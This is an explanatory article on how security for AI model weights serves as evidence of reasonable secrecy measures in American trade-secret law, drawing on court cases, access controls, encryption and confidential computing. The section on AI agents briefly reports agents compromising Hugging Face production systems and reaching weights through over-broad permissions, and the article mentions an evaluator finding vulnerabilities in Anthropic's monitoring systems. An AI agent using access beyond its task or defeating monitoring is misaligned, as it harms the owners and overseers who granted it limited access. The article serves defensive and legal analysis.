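# Model-Weight Security as Evidence of Reasonable Secrecy Measures in Trade-Secret Law

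## What trade-secret law asks of an owner of model weights

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that a business keeps secret, such as a recipe, a customer list or the settings of a machine. The owner gets this protection without registering or publishing the information, and keeps it for as long as the information stays secret. Under American statutes and their counterparts in the European Union, China and Japan, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. AI developers rely on this law to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They secure the weights with access controls, encryption, logging and other engineering measures. When a developer goes to court over a copied model, it uses these measures as evidence that it met the requirement.

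### Why developers keep weights secret

A large language model consists mostly of numbers, from a few billion to more than a trillion of them. Training starts from random values. A program has the model predict the next word in a text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, repeating this across trillions of words. Later rounds adjust the same numbers to make the model's answers more useful. Nearly all of the expense comes from this process, which requires computing time, data, and researchers who learned what works through failed attempts. The litigator Sarah Tishler, in Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, cites a reported development cost of more than $2 billion for ChatGPT-5.

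The finished file contains the result of all that spending. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without having the training data or knowing how the developer trained it. The software for running a model is short by comparison, and much of it is public. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the loss. Nobody can switch off a copied file the way a company closes a customer's account.

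Patents suit model weights poorly because a patent requires publication. The drafters of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law for the American states whose text is hosted by WIPO (the United Nations agency for intellectual property), also noted that if a court later invalidates the patent, the inventor has disclosed the invention to competitors without gaining lasting protection. Copyright traditionally protects human authorship, and it is unclear whether it covers numbers computed by an automated process. Attorneys quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* link the rise in trade-secret suits to these gaps in protection and to competition for engineers. Federal courts received 1,552 new trade-secret cases in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024, according to figures that Tishler reports in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s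 Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

### The elements of a claim

An American owner can sue under federal or state law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in federal court. A national conference of commissioners approved the Uniform Trade Secrets Act in 1979 and amended it in 1985. It applies only in states that enact it, and nearly every state has enacted some version.

The federal definition of a trade secret, in United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers "all forms and types" of business, scientific and technical information, including programs and codes, however the owner stores it. The information qualifies only if "the owner thereof has taken reasonable measures to keep such information secret" and if it has independent economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. For secrecy,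 the Uniform Act requires "efforts that are reasonable under the circumstances to maintain its secrecy". The difference in wording matters little in practice, since courts applying the federal text also consider the owner's circumstances.

To win a trade-secret claim, the owner must prove both that it has a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it, meaning wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used it. Under the federal statute, acquisition is wrongful if the defendant knew or had reason to know that someone had obtained the secret by improper means. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery. A federal claim also requires a link to interstate commerce, which a commercial AI service easily provides.

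Weights fit the definition well. Tishler thinks that frontier weights, those of the most advanced models, "comfortably satisfy" it, as compiled software has for years. That is a practitioner's opinion and she cites no ruling on weights, but the statutory text leaves a defendant little room to disagree. Congress narrowed the definition in 2016 by replacing a reference to what "the public" knows with one to what is known to another person who could profit from the information. A training trick familiar at every large laboratory is therefore not a trade secret, even if outsiders have never heard of it, and a developer that releases its weights for download has given up their secrecy.

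Another limit concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model many queries and trains a second model on its answers. Anthropic counted roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges in what it described as distillation by three Chinese companies. Tishler regards it as an open question whether distillation is lawful reverse engineering or misappropriation. She cites *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which a federal appeals court held that harvesting 43 million insurance quotes by bot could be improper even though each quote was public. Security around the weight file has little bearing on whether distillation is lawful, because the distiller never touches the file.

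### Who decides, and when

Early in a lawsuit, the defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the complaint. The judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they support a plausible claim. The judge does not weigh evidence at this stage, so an owner can usually satisfy the secrecy element by listing concrete measures.

The next stage is discovery, in which each side obtains documents and testimony from the other. Either side may then move for summary judgment, which the judge grants only if no reasonable jury could find for the opponent. Any remaining issues go to trial, where the jury decides, as a question of fact, whether the measures were reasonable. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, offers a model jury instruction for criminal trials, *Trade Secret—Defined*, that closely follows the statute's wording on this question.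 Criminal prosecutions use the same definition as civil suits but carry a heavier burden of proof.

The owner must prove that its claimed secrets could not be lawfully discovered or reverse engineered. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that in July 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies against XP Power because the trial judge had told jurors that XP Power had to prove the opposite. An owner must also say exactly what the secret is. JD Supra's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* covers a Seventh Circuit case in which the plaintiff had described what its software did but not the methods it used. The district judge had compared this to complaining of a stolen apple pie recipe without identifying the recipe. An owner of model weights has an advantage here because it can point to one exact file and identify it by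 a cryptographic fingerprint.

### Why the law demands precautions

The reasons the law requires reasonable secrecy measures determine what an owner can prove with a security control. Judge Richard Posner explained those reasons in *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries*, a 1991 Seventh Circuit decision that WIPO publishes in full.

Rockwell made newspaper printing presses and hired outside machine shops to produce some replacement parts. Each shop needed a drawing with the dimensions, tolerances, alloys and methods of manufacture, details that Rockwell believed nobody could recover from the part itself. The president of DEV, a competitor, had once worked for Rockwell. DEV also employed a man whom Rockwell had fired after a security guard caught him carrying drawings out of the plant. In discovery, Rockwell found 100 of its drawings in DEV's possession. DEV claimed to have obtained them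 lawfully from customers or machine shops, but could not show which ones.

Rockwell's precautions were mixed. It kept the drawings in a vault, admitted only authorized employees with identification, and made its 200 engineers sign confidentiality agreements and sign out each drawing. The machine shops signed agreements too, and every drawing was marked proprietary. But engineers and shops could make copies, and Rockwell did not enforce the duty to return drawings, letting even losing bidders keep theirs. Tens of thousands of copies circulated outside the vault. The district judge found these efforts too weak and granted DEV summary judgment, but the Seventh Circuit reversed.

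Posner treats precautions as evidence that the rival did something wrong. Rockwell could not prove directly that anyone had stolen the 100 drawings, but the more carefully it had guarded them, the less likely it was that DEV had obtained them honestly. This inference holds only if the precautions block honest routes more than they block theft, a condition the opinion leaves unstated. It is often easy to show that model weights meet this condition. If a developer never releases its weights and gives copies only to its own staff and its cloud provider, a rival has almost no honest way to obtain the file.

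Precautions are also evidence that the information is valuable. Posner questioned why courts, which are expensive to run, should protect information when its owner spends almost nothing on protecting it. He also argued that an owner who has let a secret slip into the public domain would get a windfall by collecting damages from someone who could have picked it up there for free.

The law does not require an owner to take every possible precaution. Posner asked whether the extra security from a further precaution would have been worth its cost, including lost productivity. Had Rockwell banned copying, a team of engineers would have had to share a single drawing. "Perfect security is not optimum security", he concluded, and because the balance depends on the facts of each business, a judge can settle it on summary judgment "only in an extreme case". The same reasoning applies to an AI laboratory,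 whose researchers must load weights to test and improve a model. It also helps explain why the law requires much less than security experts recommend for defending against a state's intelligence service. The Los Angeles Times' *Rockwell Graphic Wins Injunction* reports that a jury later sided with Rockwell, which won $2.67 million and an injunction.

Secrecy measures also serve to notify others that the information is a trade secret. Posner drew a comparison with trademarks, where an infringer may not know that a mark belongs to anyone if its owner never polices it. Notice matters even more in trade-secret law because liability depends on what the defendant knew or had reason to know. The official comment to the Uniform Act accordingly lists telling employees that a trade secret exists among the efforts that courts have accepted as reasonable, along with need-to-know limits and control of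 access to the plant.

A single control rarely serves all these purposes. Encrypting the weights costs money and prevents casual copying, so it is good evidence that the weights are valuable and that a copy was wrongfully taken. But an engineer who works with the decrypted file cannot learn from the encryption what they may do with it. A confidentiality agreement costs almost nothing and does not physically stop anyone from copying the weights, but it makes it very hard for those who sign it to plead ignorance.

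### AI cases so far

As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a frontier developer's security for its weights amounts to reasonable measures. The closest case is *United States v. Ding*, a prosecution in which a jury considered Google's protection of its AI chip and data-center technology. For weights, lawyers have to argue from cases about drawings, source code and databases.

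A suit between two frontier developers might have produced a ruling, but the court dismissed it on other grounds. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025 after eight engineers and executives had left within a few months, most of them for OpenAI. One had reportedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026, with permission to amend it. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reports that she accepted that xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees. But OpenAI was the only defendant, and xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the taking or that the employees used the material after joining OpenAI. She wrote, "Mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation".

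xAI's amended complaint concentrated on one engineer, Xuechen Li, and a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that he had disclosed training techniques behind its Grok 4 model. Lin dismissed the case for good on June 15, 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), she found that asking candidates about past work is routine and does not imply a request for secrets. Li has denied wrongdoing.

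Tishler's analysis shows how much depended on notice. xAI's theory was that Li had shown or read aloud a slide marked "confidential". For OpenAI to have known what it was receiving, its engineers would have had to understand that the word referred to xAI's confidences, when it could equally have meant Li's own promise to OpenAI to keep the recruitment quiet. They would also have had to recognize that the material was a trade secret and not merely sensitive. xAI offered no facts to rule out the innocent readings. Lin also held that passively receiving information is not the same as acquiring it. Better security at xAI would have fixed neither problem, although a more specific label on the slide might have helped with notice. OpenAI then asked the court to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 of OpenAI's legal fees.

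Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 with a fuller set of allegations. According to Tishler, Apple says that a former engineer kept a company laptop, exploited an authentication bug to reach its network after leaving, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. It also says that an OpenAI executive who had come from Apple gave recruits an internal document, marked "Need to Know", on Apple's security checks for departing staff. Apple argues that because of this document the executive cannot plead ignorance, which makes a security procedure evidence of the defendant's knowledge. In October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). The trial is set for July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until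 July 2027* (2026). The secrets in dispute concern hardware, so even a full ruling on Apple's precautions would apply to model weights only by analogy.

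## Access controls and limits on who may see the weights

An access control is a technical rule that determines which people, programs or machines may open a file or system. Developers follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each account only the access its task requires. Owners usually cite access controls among their main evidence of reasonable measures, but American judges have often found them insufficient. In several of those cases, the controls worked as designed, and the owner lost because the people it let in had never promised to keep the information confidential.

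### A request to read the file

At a developer with strict controls, a researcher's request to load the weights of an unreleased model, for example to find out why it fails at some task, has to pass six checks.

The researcher first signs in with a password and a security key, a small device that answers a cryptographic challenge only from the genuine site. The developer requires the key because people reuse passwords and type them into fake sites. The sign-in system then accepts only laptops that the company issued and manages, so a stolen password and key do not work from a stranger's machine. Finally, it checks the researcher's role. Members of a named group, such as the team that runs training, may request the weights, and the system refuses everyone else, including senior executives.

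A researcher with the right role must still submit a request naming the model, the purpose and the duration, which a second authorized person approves or rejects. A corrupt employee therefore cannot get the weights alone, and an attacker who takes over one account still needs another. The approval expires after a few hours, so nobody has to remember to withdraw it. It also works only on a few servers, which block large outgoing transfers. The researcher's program runs there, next to the weights, and sends back measurements and text, so the researcher gets results without holding a copy of the weights.

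Every server that handles customer requests loads the model's weights into memory, so a model in commercial use cannot be kept on one machine. The developer can still limit the number of places from which a person could read out the whole file, and the research organization RAND advises developers to reduce both the number of copies and the number of people with access to them.

Different access controls serve the different purposes that Posner gave for the secrecy requirement. The server limit is the main support for inferring that a rival did something wrong, because it rules out honest ways of getting a copy. The identity and role checks also support that inference by reducing the number of people who could have mislaid a copy. The second approval and the time limit are evidence that the weights are valuable, because they take up highly paid employees' time and no company imposes them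 on its ordinary files. The sign-in and the device check are weaker evidence of value, because most large companies also apply them to email.

Notice has the weakest support. Requesting access is the only step that requires one person to explain anything to another, so the developer can use the request form to state that the weights are a trade secret and have the researcher acknowledge it.

The statute does not define how strict access controls must be. In *"Reasonable [Cybersecurity] Measures" for Digital Trade Secrets*, Raj Sachdev (2025) proposes that judges first consider the secret's value, where and how the owner stores it, and who or what may want it, and then assess particular measures. Under that approach, frontier weights call for stronger measures than a customer list does.

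Judges have also given weight to the number of copies. In September 2025 Judge Pamela Chen let a trade-secret claim over a Wu-Tang Clan album go forward against its former owner, Martin Shkreli. Jenner & Block's *Once Upon a Time in Trade Secret Law* describes the ruling as the first to recognize a musical work as a trade secret under the federal act. Chen emphasized that the album was unreleased and existed in only one copy, according to Cullen and Dykman's *Claims That Wu-Tang Clan's One-of-a-Kind Album Is a Trade Secret*. But Shkreli had also held the album under contractual confidentiality restrictions lasting 88 years, according to Mondaq's *Mic Drop*.

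### Turret Labs v. CargoSprint

Turret Labs made Dock EnRoll, a program for paying fees and scheduling air-cargo shipments as customs releases them. It licensed the program exclusively to Lufthansa Cargo Americas and left Lufthansa to vet users and grant access. Turret Labs alleged that a competitor, CargoSprint, and its chief executive gained access by posing as freight forwarders, the firms that arrange shipping for others. The two then allegedly reached parts of the system closed to ordinary users, reverse engineered the software and built an identical program.

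The complaint in *Turret Labs v. CargoSprint* (2022) listed many security measures. The servers were kept in monitored cages inside a data center with restricted entry, and nobody could use the software without a username and password that Lufthansa had approved. The district judge still dismissed the case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit affirmed the dismissal in March 2022.

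Turret Labs claimed the functions of its software as its secret, and every user could see them. For that kind of secret, the appeals judges wrote, the analysis will often depend on who gets access and whether those people have agreed to confidentiality. Turret Labs had not alleged that Lufthansa or any user owed it a duty of confidentiality, or that Lufthansa had to restrict access to forwarders who did. Any user could have studied and copied the program. "Secured physical servers are largely irrelevant" in that situation, they wrote. They contrasted a Ninth Circuit case, *InteliClear v. ETC Global Holdings* (2020), in which the owner had encrypted and compiled its source code and also made its licensees agree to confidentiality.

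Turret Labs also hinted that the defendants had used an ordinary log-in to hack into the program's internal workings. This did not help its claim, because the company never explained how any of its measures might have prevented the hack. An owner of weights can avoid that mistake by alleging which check the taker evaded and how.

The decision is a summary order, which does not bind later courts, and its main reason applies poorly to weights. A customer who chats with a model sees its answers but cannot see the weights that produced them, so the caged server matters a great deal for keeping weights secret. The reasoning does apply to anyone who receives the weights file.

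### Negative v. McNamara

Negative, a company that sells underwear and loungewear, hired Melissa McNamara as a freelancer in 2019 to forecast demand. It gave her access to its Google Drive and its account on Shopify, a sales platform. According to the complaint, she spent her last week, in May 2023, downloading product designs, pricing information and the entire customer database. She allegedly copied files, changed the settings to hide the copies from colleagues, and shared them with her personal email account.

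In *Negative, Inc. v. McNamara* (2025), the company's controls resembled the first half of the sequence for weights. Negative required multi-factor sign-in, shared files on a need-to-know basis, circulated some in a view-only form that blocked downloading and printing, and cut off access when people left. Judge Nina Morrison nevertheless dismissed the federal claims because Negative had not alleged that it ever told McNamara, or anyone else, that the information was secret. Morrison wrote that if such measures were enough, many everyday workplace login procedures would let employers later declare the information a trade secret.

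*Tools of the Trade (Secrets)*, by the law firm Mintz, treats the case as a warning against uniform controls, because a company that protects everything the same way has not marked anything out as a trade secret. Morrison's remark about everyday log-ins supports that reading, but she relied mainly on the company's silence, and some of the controls that Negative described did distinguish between files. A 2018 Illinois case, *Opus Fund Services v. Theorem Fund Services*, supports the point more directly. The judge found that the plaintiff had done "nothing to differentiate its protective measures" from those for its other corporate information, as quoted in Law360's *'Reasonable Measures' For Protecting Trade Secrets* (2019). In 2025 the Tenth Circuit likewise required more than "normal business precautions" in *Snyder v. Beam Technologies*, summarized in Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets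 Year in Review*. A developer that requires a second approval for access to the weights and to little else has a good answer to this objection.

Negative also sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, and lost because McNamara's credentials opened the files she took. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a person exceeds authorized access only by entering an area of a computer that is off limits to them, a test it called "gates-up-or-down." McNamara's motive and her efforts at concealment therefore made no difference. By the same logic, an engineer whose role includes reading the weights does not violate this part of the statute by copying them for a rival, but a colleague who gets around the role check may well do so. Narrowing roles under least privilege thus gives a developer a second legal claim against more of its staff.

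### Why judges look for a contract as well

Access controls limit who can open the weights, but not what those people do with them afterward. People with authorized access cause most trade-secret disputes. An engineer who has permission to read the weights does nothing improper by reading them. The wrong begins when the engineer breaches a duty to keep them confidential, and the owner has to show where that duty came from. Employment alone may imply it, but freelancers, suppliers and customers often have no such duty unless they signed an agreement.

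Courts in several recent cases have treated technical access controls as insufficient without other secrecy measures. *Using Contracts As Evidence Of Trade Secret Protection* (Frederick, Gabranski and Walther, 2024) describes *Freedom Capital Group v. Blue Metric Group*, a case whose facts are closer than most to a modern technology company's. The owner kept its database on cloud servers, gave each user individual credentials with two-factor authentication, and tracked access. But it had no confidentiality agreements, labels or training, and it had given independent contractors access. In July 2024 a federal judge in Tennessee refused a preliminary injunction because the owner was unlikely to prove it had taken reasonable measures. Four months earlier, a Massachusetts judge had held in *Koch Acton v. Koller* that password protection without other secrecy measures is generally insufficient.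 The law firm McGuireWoods reports a similar ruling from March 2025 in *Superb Motors v. Deo*, where a New York federal court found firewalls, usernames and passwords inadequate by themselves.

A contract without technical limits may not qualify as a reasonable secrecy measure. The judge in *Opus* held that a confidentiality agreement "without more, is not enough", although the Fourth Circuit in *Sherbrooke v. Mayer* (2025) accepted agreements alone at the pleading stage. A signed agreement shows that the employee knew of a duty, but not that the owner thought the weights needed more protection than other files. People who never signed could also still obtain the weights by honest means.

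Statistics on older cases suggest that judges give agreements the most credit. *A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts* (Almeling, Snyder and colleagues, 2010) examines 394 written decisions by federal district judges from 1950 to 2008. In more than 85% of the cases, the accused was the owner's employee or business partner. Judges ruled expressly on reasonable measures in 37% of the decisions. Owners won on that point 88 times and lost 52 times, with six mixed results.

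The team then ran a logistic regression, which estimates how each measure changes the odds of a favorable ruling while holding the other measures constant. The odds of a finding of reasonable efforts were almost 25 times higher when the owner had agreements with employees and almost 43 times higher when it had agreements with business partners. They were more than 18 times higher when the owner restricted access to certain people, for instance by a need-to-know rule.

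These multiples apply to odds. If an owner without employee agreements had an even chance of winning the point, multiplying the odds by 25 would raise the chance to about 96%. The sizes of the multiples are also uncertain. The software dropped several cases because of collinearity, meaning that measures overlapped too closely for their effects to be separated, and Almeling and colleagues warn that this can inflate the ratios. Judges also rarely list every precaution an owner took, so a measure missing from an opinion may still have existed. In their summary, the researchers describe only the two kinds of agreement as significantly associated with success, so restricted access is the weakest of the three findings.

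The same team next studied state courts, analyzing 2,077 appellate decisions from 1995 to 2009 and coding 358 of them, according to *New Article on Trade Secret Litigation in State Courts Released* (2011). *David Almeling's O'Melveny Team Does It Again* (Todd, 2011) reports that, again, only agreements with employees and agreements with third parties predicted success on this element. In the employment law firm Littler's account of the study, employee agreements rank first, followed by physical protections, computer safeguards and third-party agreements. The two accounts are compatible if the ranking reflects how often judges mentioned each measure. Passwords, for example, would appear in many opinions without predicting success if winners and losers both used them.

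The federal sample ends in 2008 and the state sample in 2009, before most companies moved their files to the cloud, and neither deals with model weights. But computer-based protections already appeared in 13% of the federal decisions from 2008, up from 4% of those from earlier years. Almeling and his colleagues inferred that judges had come to expect such protections and could be suspicious when they were missing. On this evidence, a developer that wants to win needs agreements as well as the technical controls that keep it from looking careless.

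### Cloud hosts, customers and evaluators

Few developers own all the data centers they use, so the weights are often stored on a cloud company's machines. According to Brooks Kushman's *Protecting Your Best Kept Secrets*, using a vendor does not shift the owner's responsibility to show reasonable measures. *Turret Labs* shows that the contract should require the host to keep the weights confidential and to give access only to people who owe the same duty, including its own contractors. In that case, Lufthansa had made neither promise, as far as the complaint showed.

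Most customers send text to the developer's servers and receive text back, so the developer does not need a confidentiality agreement to stop them from reading the weights. A bank or government agency that insists on running the model on its own machines holds a copy. A developer that agrees to this without a confidentiality clause risks the result in *Farmers Edge v. Farmobile* (2020), an Eighth Circuit case cited in *Turret Labs*. The owner in that case had not taken reasonable steps, because it had shared information with a third party that had no obligation to keep it secret. A developer also cannot count on industry custom to fill the gap. In *Jacam v. Shepard* (2024), the Eighth Circuit left open that an industry might have an implied duty of secrecy, but the owner had proved only that customers did not usually share prices.

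Frederick and colleagues also describe how Viking Therapeutics, a drug developer, shared information with potential partners. Viking vetted them, required a signed agreement before disclosing anything, and shared the minimum that each partnership needed, which applies the principle of least privilege to another company. In October 2024, an administrative judge at the US International Trade Commission found these measures reasonable.

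Outside evaluators are a hard case for that principle because their work requires broad access. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, had begun to receive "employee-like access". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It instead shares that information with evaluators, who publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

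An evaluator using company equipment can pass the same device check as an employee. The duty of confidence is harder to extend to evaluators, because METR's staff do not work for Anthropic and a court might not imply one, so the contract has to impose it. The arrangement has already produced some evidence that Anthropic enforces its terms. Three weeks after the announcement, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold confidential material that would speed up rival developers. Rockwell, by contrast, never enforced its rule that machine shops return their drawings. A company that reviews material before release and removes what rivals could use can show a judge that it enforces its agreements.

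Evaluators also create evidence that a defendant could use. METR lists an exercise in which a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several novel vulnerabilities. In a lawsuit over stolen weights, the defendant would request such findings in discovery and ask when the developer fixed each flaw. Commissioning the test supports the developer's claim that it took reasonable measures, but failing to fix a known vulnerability would weaken that claim.

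### AI agents that hold accounts

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks through software tools. To reach files, it needs its own account or someone else's. The simplest way to set up a coding agent is to give it all the permissions of the engineer who starts it. If those permissions include access to the weights, the agent can read them while working on something unrelated.

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot sign an agreement or owe a duty of confidence. Its operator can instruct it to keep the weights secret, which may influence what it does but gives the owner nobody to sue. The contract has to bind the person or company that runs the agent, and access controls are the only barrier for the agent itself. After AI agents compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, Matt Nealon's *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue*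 advised companies updating their trade-secret protections to examine their agents' permissions and technical limitations carefully. It described court guidance on liability in such situations as uncertain.

A developer can adapt the same six checks to agents. It can give each agent its own account, so that the records show whether the agent or the engineer who started it opened a file, and give that account fewer permissions than the engineer has. It should also reserve the second approval for a human. Two agents built on the same model may be fooled by the same trick, so a second agent's approval may add almost no protection. Neither agent can later testify that it understood the weights were secret. When another company supplies the agent, that company needs a confidentiality agreement, just as a cloud host does, because whatever the agent reads may pass through the supplier's servers.

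### Hypothetical: 1,500 readers, then 40

A hypothetical developer has 3,000 staff, all of whom have signed confidentiality agreements. At first, 1,500 of them can read the weights, because the company keeps the file with ordinary research data in storage open to everyone in a technical job. Later, the company moves the weights to a separate store with the six checks and limits read access to the 40 people who run training and maintain the servers. The other 1,460 people who used to have access now send their experiments to those servers and get results back.

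If 1,500 people could read the weights, the developer would very probably survive a motion to dismiss and would have a fair case before a jury. Rockwell got a trial even though copies were circulating outside its vault. The defendant would focus on the shared storage, asking why a support engineer needed the company's most valuable file and arguing from *Opus* that the developer had treated the weights like any other file. Defense lawyers made a similar point about Google's wide internal access in *United States v. Ding*.

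The cut to 40 answers that argument. It also gives the developer some evidence of the file's value, since 1,460 people now work a little more slowly to protect its secrecy. It strengthens the inference of wrongdoing only by making accidental release less likely, because a rival had no other honest way to get the file from the 1,500 readers. Suppose, for illustration, that each reader has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of exposing the file by mistake. The chance of at least one exposure in a year is then 1 − 0.9999^1500, or about 14%, with 1,500 readers, and about 0.4% with 40. A rival who claims to have found the weights on a public server is therefore much less believable after the change. The hacking statute also becomes more useful, because the 1,460 former readers no longer have permission to open the file.

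If ten of the 40 are contractors who never signed anything, the developer may be worse off under the cases decided so far than it was with 1,500 readers who had all signed. The outcome in *Freedom Capital* depended on unsigned contractors, and in *Taylor Made Express v. Kidd* (2024) an Illinois federal judge counted it against the owner that some people with access had no agreement. An engineer would still consider the 40-person arrangement far safer, because an attacker would have many fewer accounts to take over.

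The date of the change matters as well. Under Massachusetts law, for example, the owner's efforts must have been reasonable "at the time of the alleged misappropriation". If a thief copied the weights while 1,500 people could still read them, the developer has to defend that level of access in court, even if it restricted access later.

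## Encryption and confidential computing

A developer's access controls apply only to requests made through its own sign-in system, so they do not stop a technician who pulls a disk out of a server or an administrator at the cloud company that owns the machine. Encryption guards against both by scrambling the weights with a key, a long random number, so that a copy of the file is useless to anyone without the key. But ordinary encryption does not protect the weights while the model is running. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during that time by processing data inside a hardware-protected area of a chip.

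### Stored, moving and in use

Weights at rest are stored on disks and in backups. Developers usually encrypt stored files with AES, a cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Cloud providers often encrypt whole disks automatically. Whole-disk encryption protects the weights if someone steals the disk, but not if someone breaks into the running server, because the server decrypts whatever it reads. Encrypting the weight file separately, under its own key, also prevents storage administrators from reading it.

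Weights are in transit when a developer copies them from the training cluster to the servers that handle customer requests, often in another data center. The two machines establish a temporary key using public-key cryptography, in which each side publishes one number and keeps a related number secret. The sending machine encrypts the weights with the temporary key, so someone who taps the line records only scrambled data. Both machines discard the key after the transfer.

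Weights in use are harder to protect. To answer a prompt, a chip multiplies numbers derived from the prompt by the unencrypted weights. The server therefore decrypts the file and loads it into memory, where the weights stay while the model is in service. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the Substack writer elsiejang1, lists the software that can read this memory: the operating system, the cloud provider's administrative tools, and the hypervisor, which lets several virtual machines share one server. *Mind the Trust Gap*, by the Stanford researchers Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), found that other techniques for keeping data private during processing either make the model's answers worse or run several orders of magnitude slower.

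### Who holds the key

Usually, one key encrypts the weights and a master key encrypts that key. The master key never leaves a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that does its encryption internally. A server that needs the weights sends the encrypted key to a key-management service, which checks whether the server is authorized, has the module decrypt the key, and records the request. If different people run the storage and the key service, a corrupt administrator needs an accomplice to decrypt the weights.

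A developer that has given a supplier an encrypted copy of the weights can also cut off access by refusing all further key requests. The copy is then useless unless the supplier saved the key or the decrypted weights. Rockwell let losing bidders keep its drawings and had no way to make those copies unreadable.

How a developer manages its keys may be better evidence of reasonable secrecy measures than the encryption itself. Automatic disk encryption covers routine files as well as the weights, so a defendant could object, as in *Opus*, that the owner did nothing to set its secret apart from other information. A developer can answer that objection if it gives the weights a separate key that only a short list of servers may request, because someone at the company had to decide that the weights needed their own key.

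### How American courts have treated encryption and passwords

American judges count encryption in the owner's favor, generally as one measure among several. Smith and Withers, of the law firm Brooks Kushman, list it with passwords, multi-factor authentication and antivirus software among the practices that courts have cited as evidence of serious digital security. In *Pliteq v. Mostafa*, a company kept its trade secrets entirely on cloud systems. It combined digital safeguards with limited access, regular IT audits and keycards, and the court found its measures reasonable. Another federal court, in California, held that an owner need not be an "impenetrable fortress".

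The courts in *Koch Acton* and *Superb Motors* treated passwords alone as weak evidence of reasonable secrecy measures. Courts would probably view encryption alone the same way, since an authorized user sees the decrypted data. The owner in *InteliClear* used confidentiality agreements as well as encryption.

Encryption provides better evidence of a rival's wrongdoing than a password does, because an encrypted file stays encrypted after it is copied off the system, while a password protects only the system itself. If a rival holds readable weights, somebody must have obtained the key or copied the weights after a server decrypted them. Neither is easy to do by accident, so the rival will struggle to offer an innocent explanation.

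### Confidential computing step by step

Confidential computing starts with a protected area called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The processor encrypts the memory of one virtual machine with a key that stays inside the chip. The host can still start and shut down the machine, but reading the machine's memory yields only scrambled data. Programs inside run normally, according to the *Confidential Computing Primer* that Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, wrote for its customers.

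Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to extend to them. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes how hardware firewalls keep the host's operating system and administrators out of a region of GPU memory. The main processor encrypts the weights before sending them to the GPU. The GPU decrypts them in the protected region only after its own security components have verified the environment.

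The chip's protected area gives the owner evidence of a barrier around the weights. An administrator at the hosting company who obtains the weights cannot credibly claim that he came across them while repairing a server, because he would have had to defeat the chip's protection first.

Before sending anything secret, the developer has to check that the protected area is real and runs the right software, a process called remote attestation. As the protected machine starts, the chip computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software loaded into it, which changes if even one line of code changes. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key tied to that chip and sends the signed report to the developer's checking service. The service verifies the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.

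The attestation report can later help the owner prove which software had access to the weights. According to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, each of its attestation tokens identifies the environment, the policy that the service applied and the time of the check. The owner would still have to authenticate these records in court, as with any log. Attestation also cannot show that the approved software is secure. An approved program with a bug that writes the weights to an open folder would still pass the check.

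If the report satisfies the owner's policy, the key service releases the key in a form that only the protected area can read. The release policy is probably the best evidence in the process that the owner treated the weights as secret, because the owner wrote it before any dispute arose and it specifies which machines may read the weights and under what conditions.

Finally, the software decrypts the weights inside the protected area. Because the key was never sent anywhere else, the owner can try to prove that the host could never read the weights. Rockwell had no such proof about its machine shops. A developer whose cloud host never had a usable key can rule out the host as an innocent source of the weights. The developer also has a partial answer to *Turret Labs*, where Lufthansa had not promised confidentiality, because a host that cannot read the weights cannot disclose them. The developer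 should still get a written promise of confidentiality from the host.

People with physical access to a server have defeated some of these protections, so an owner should not claim that they make theft impossible.

### Designs from NVIDIA, Anthropic and Cohere

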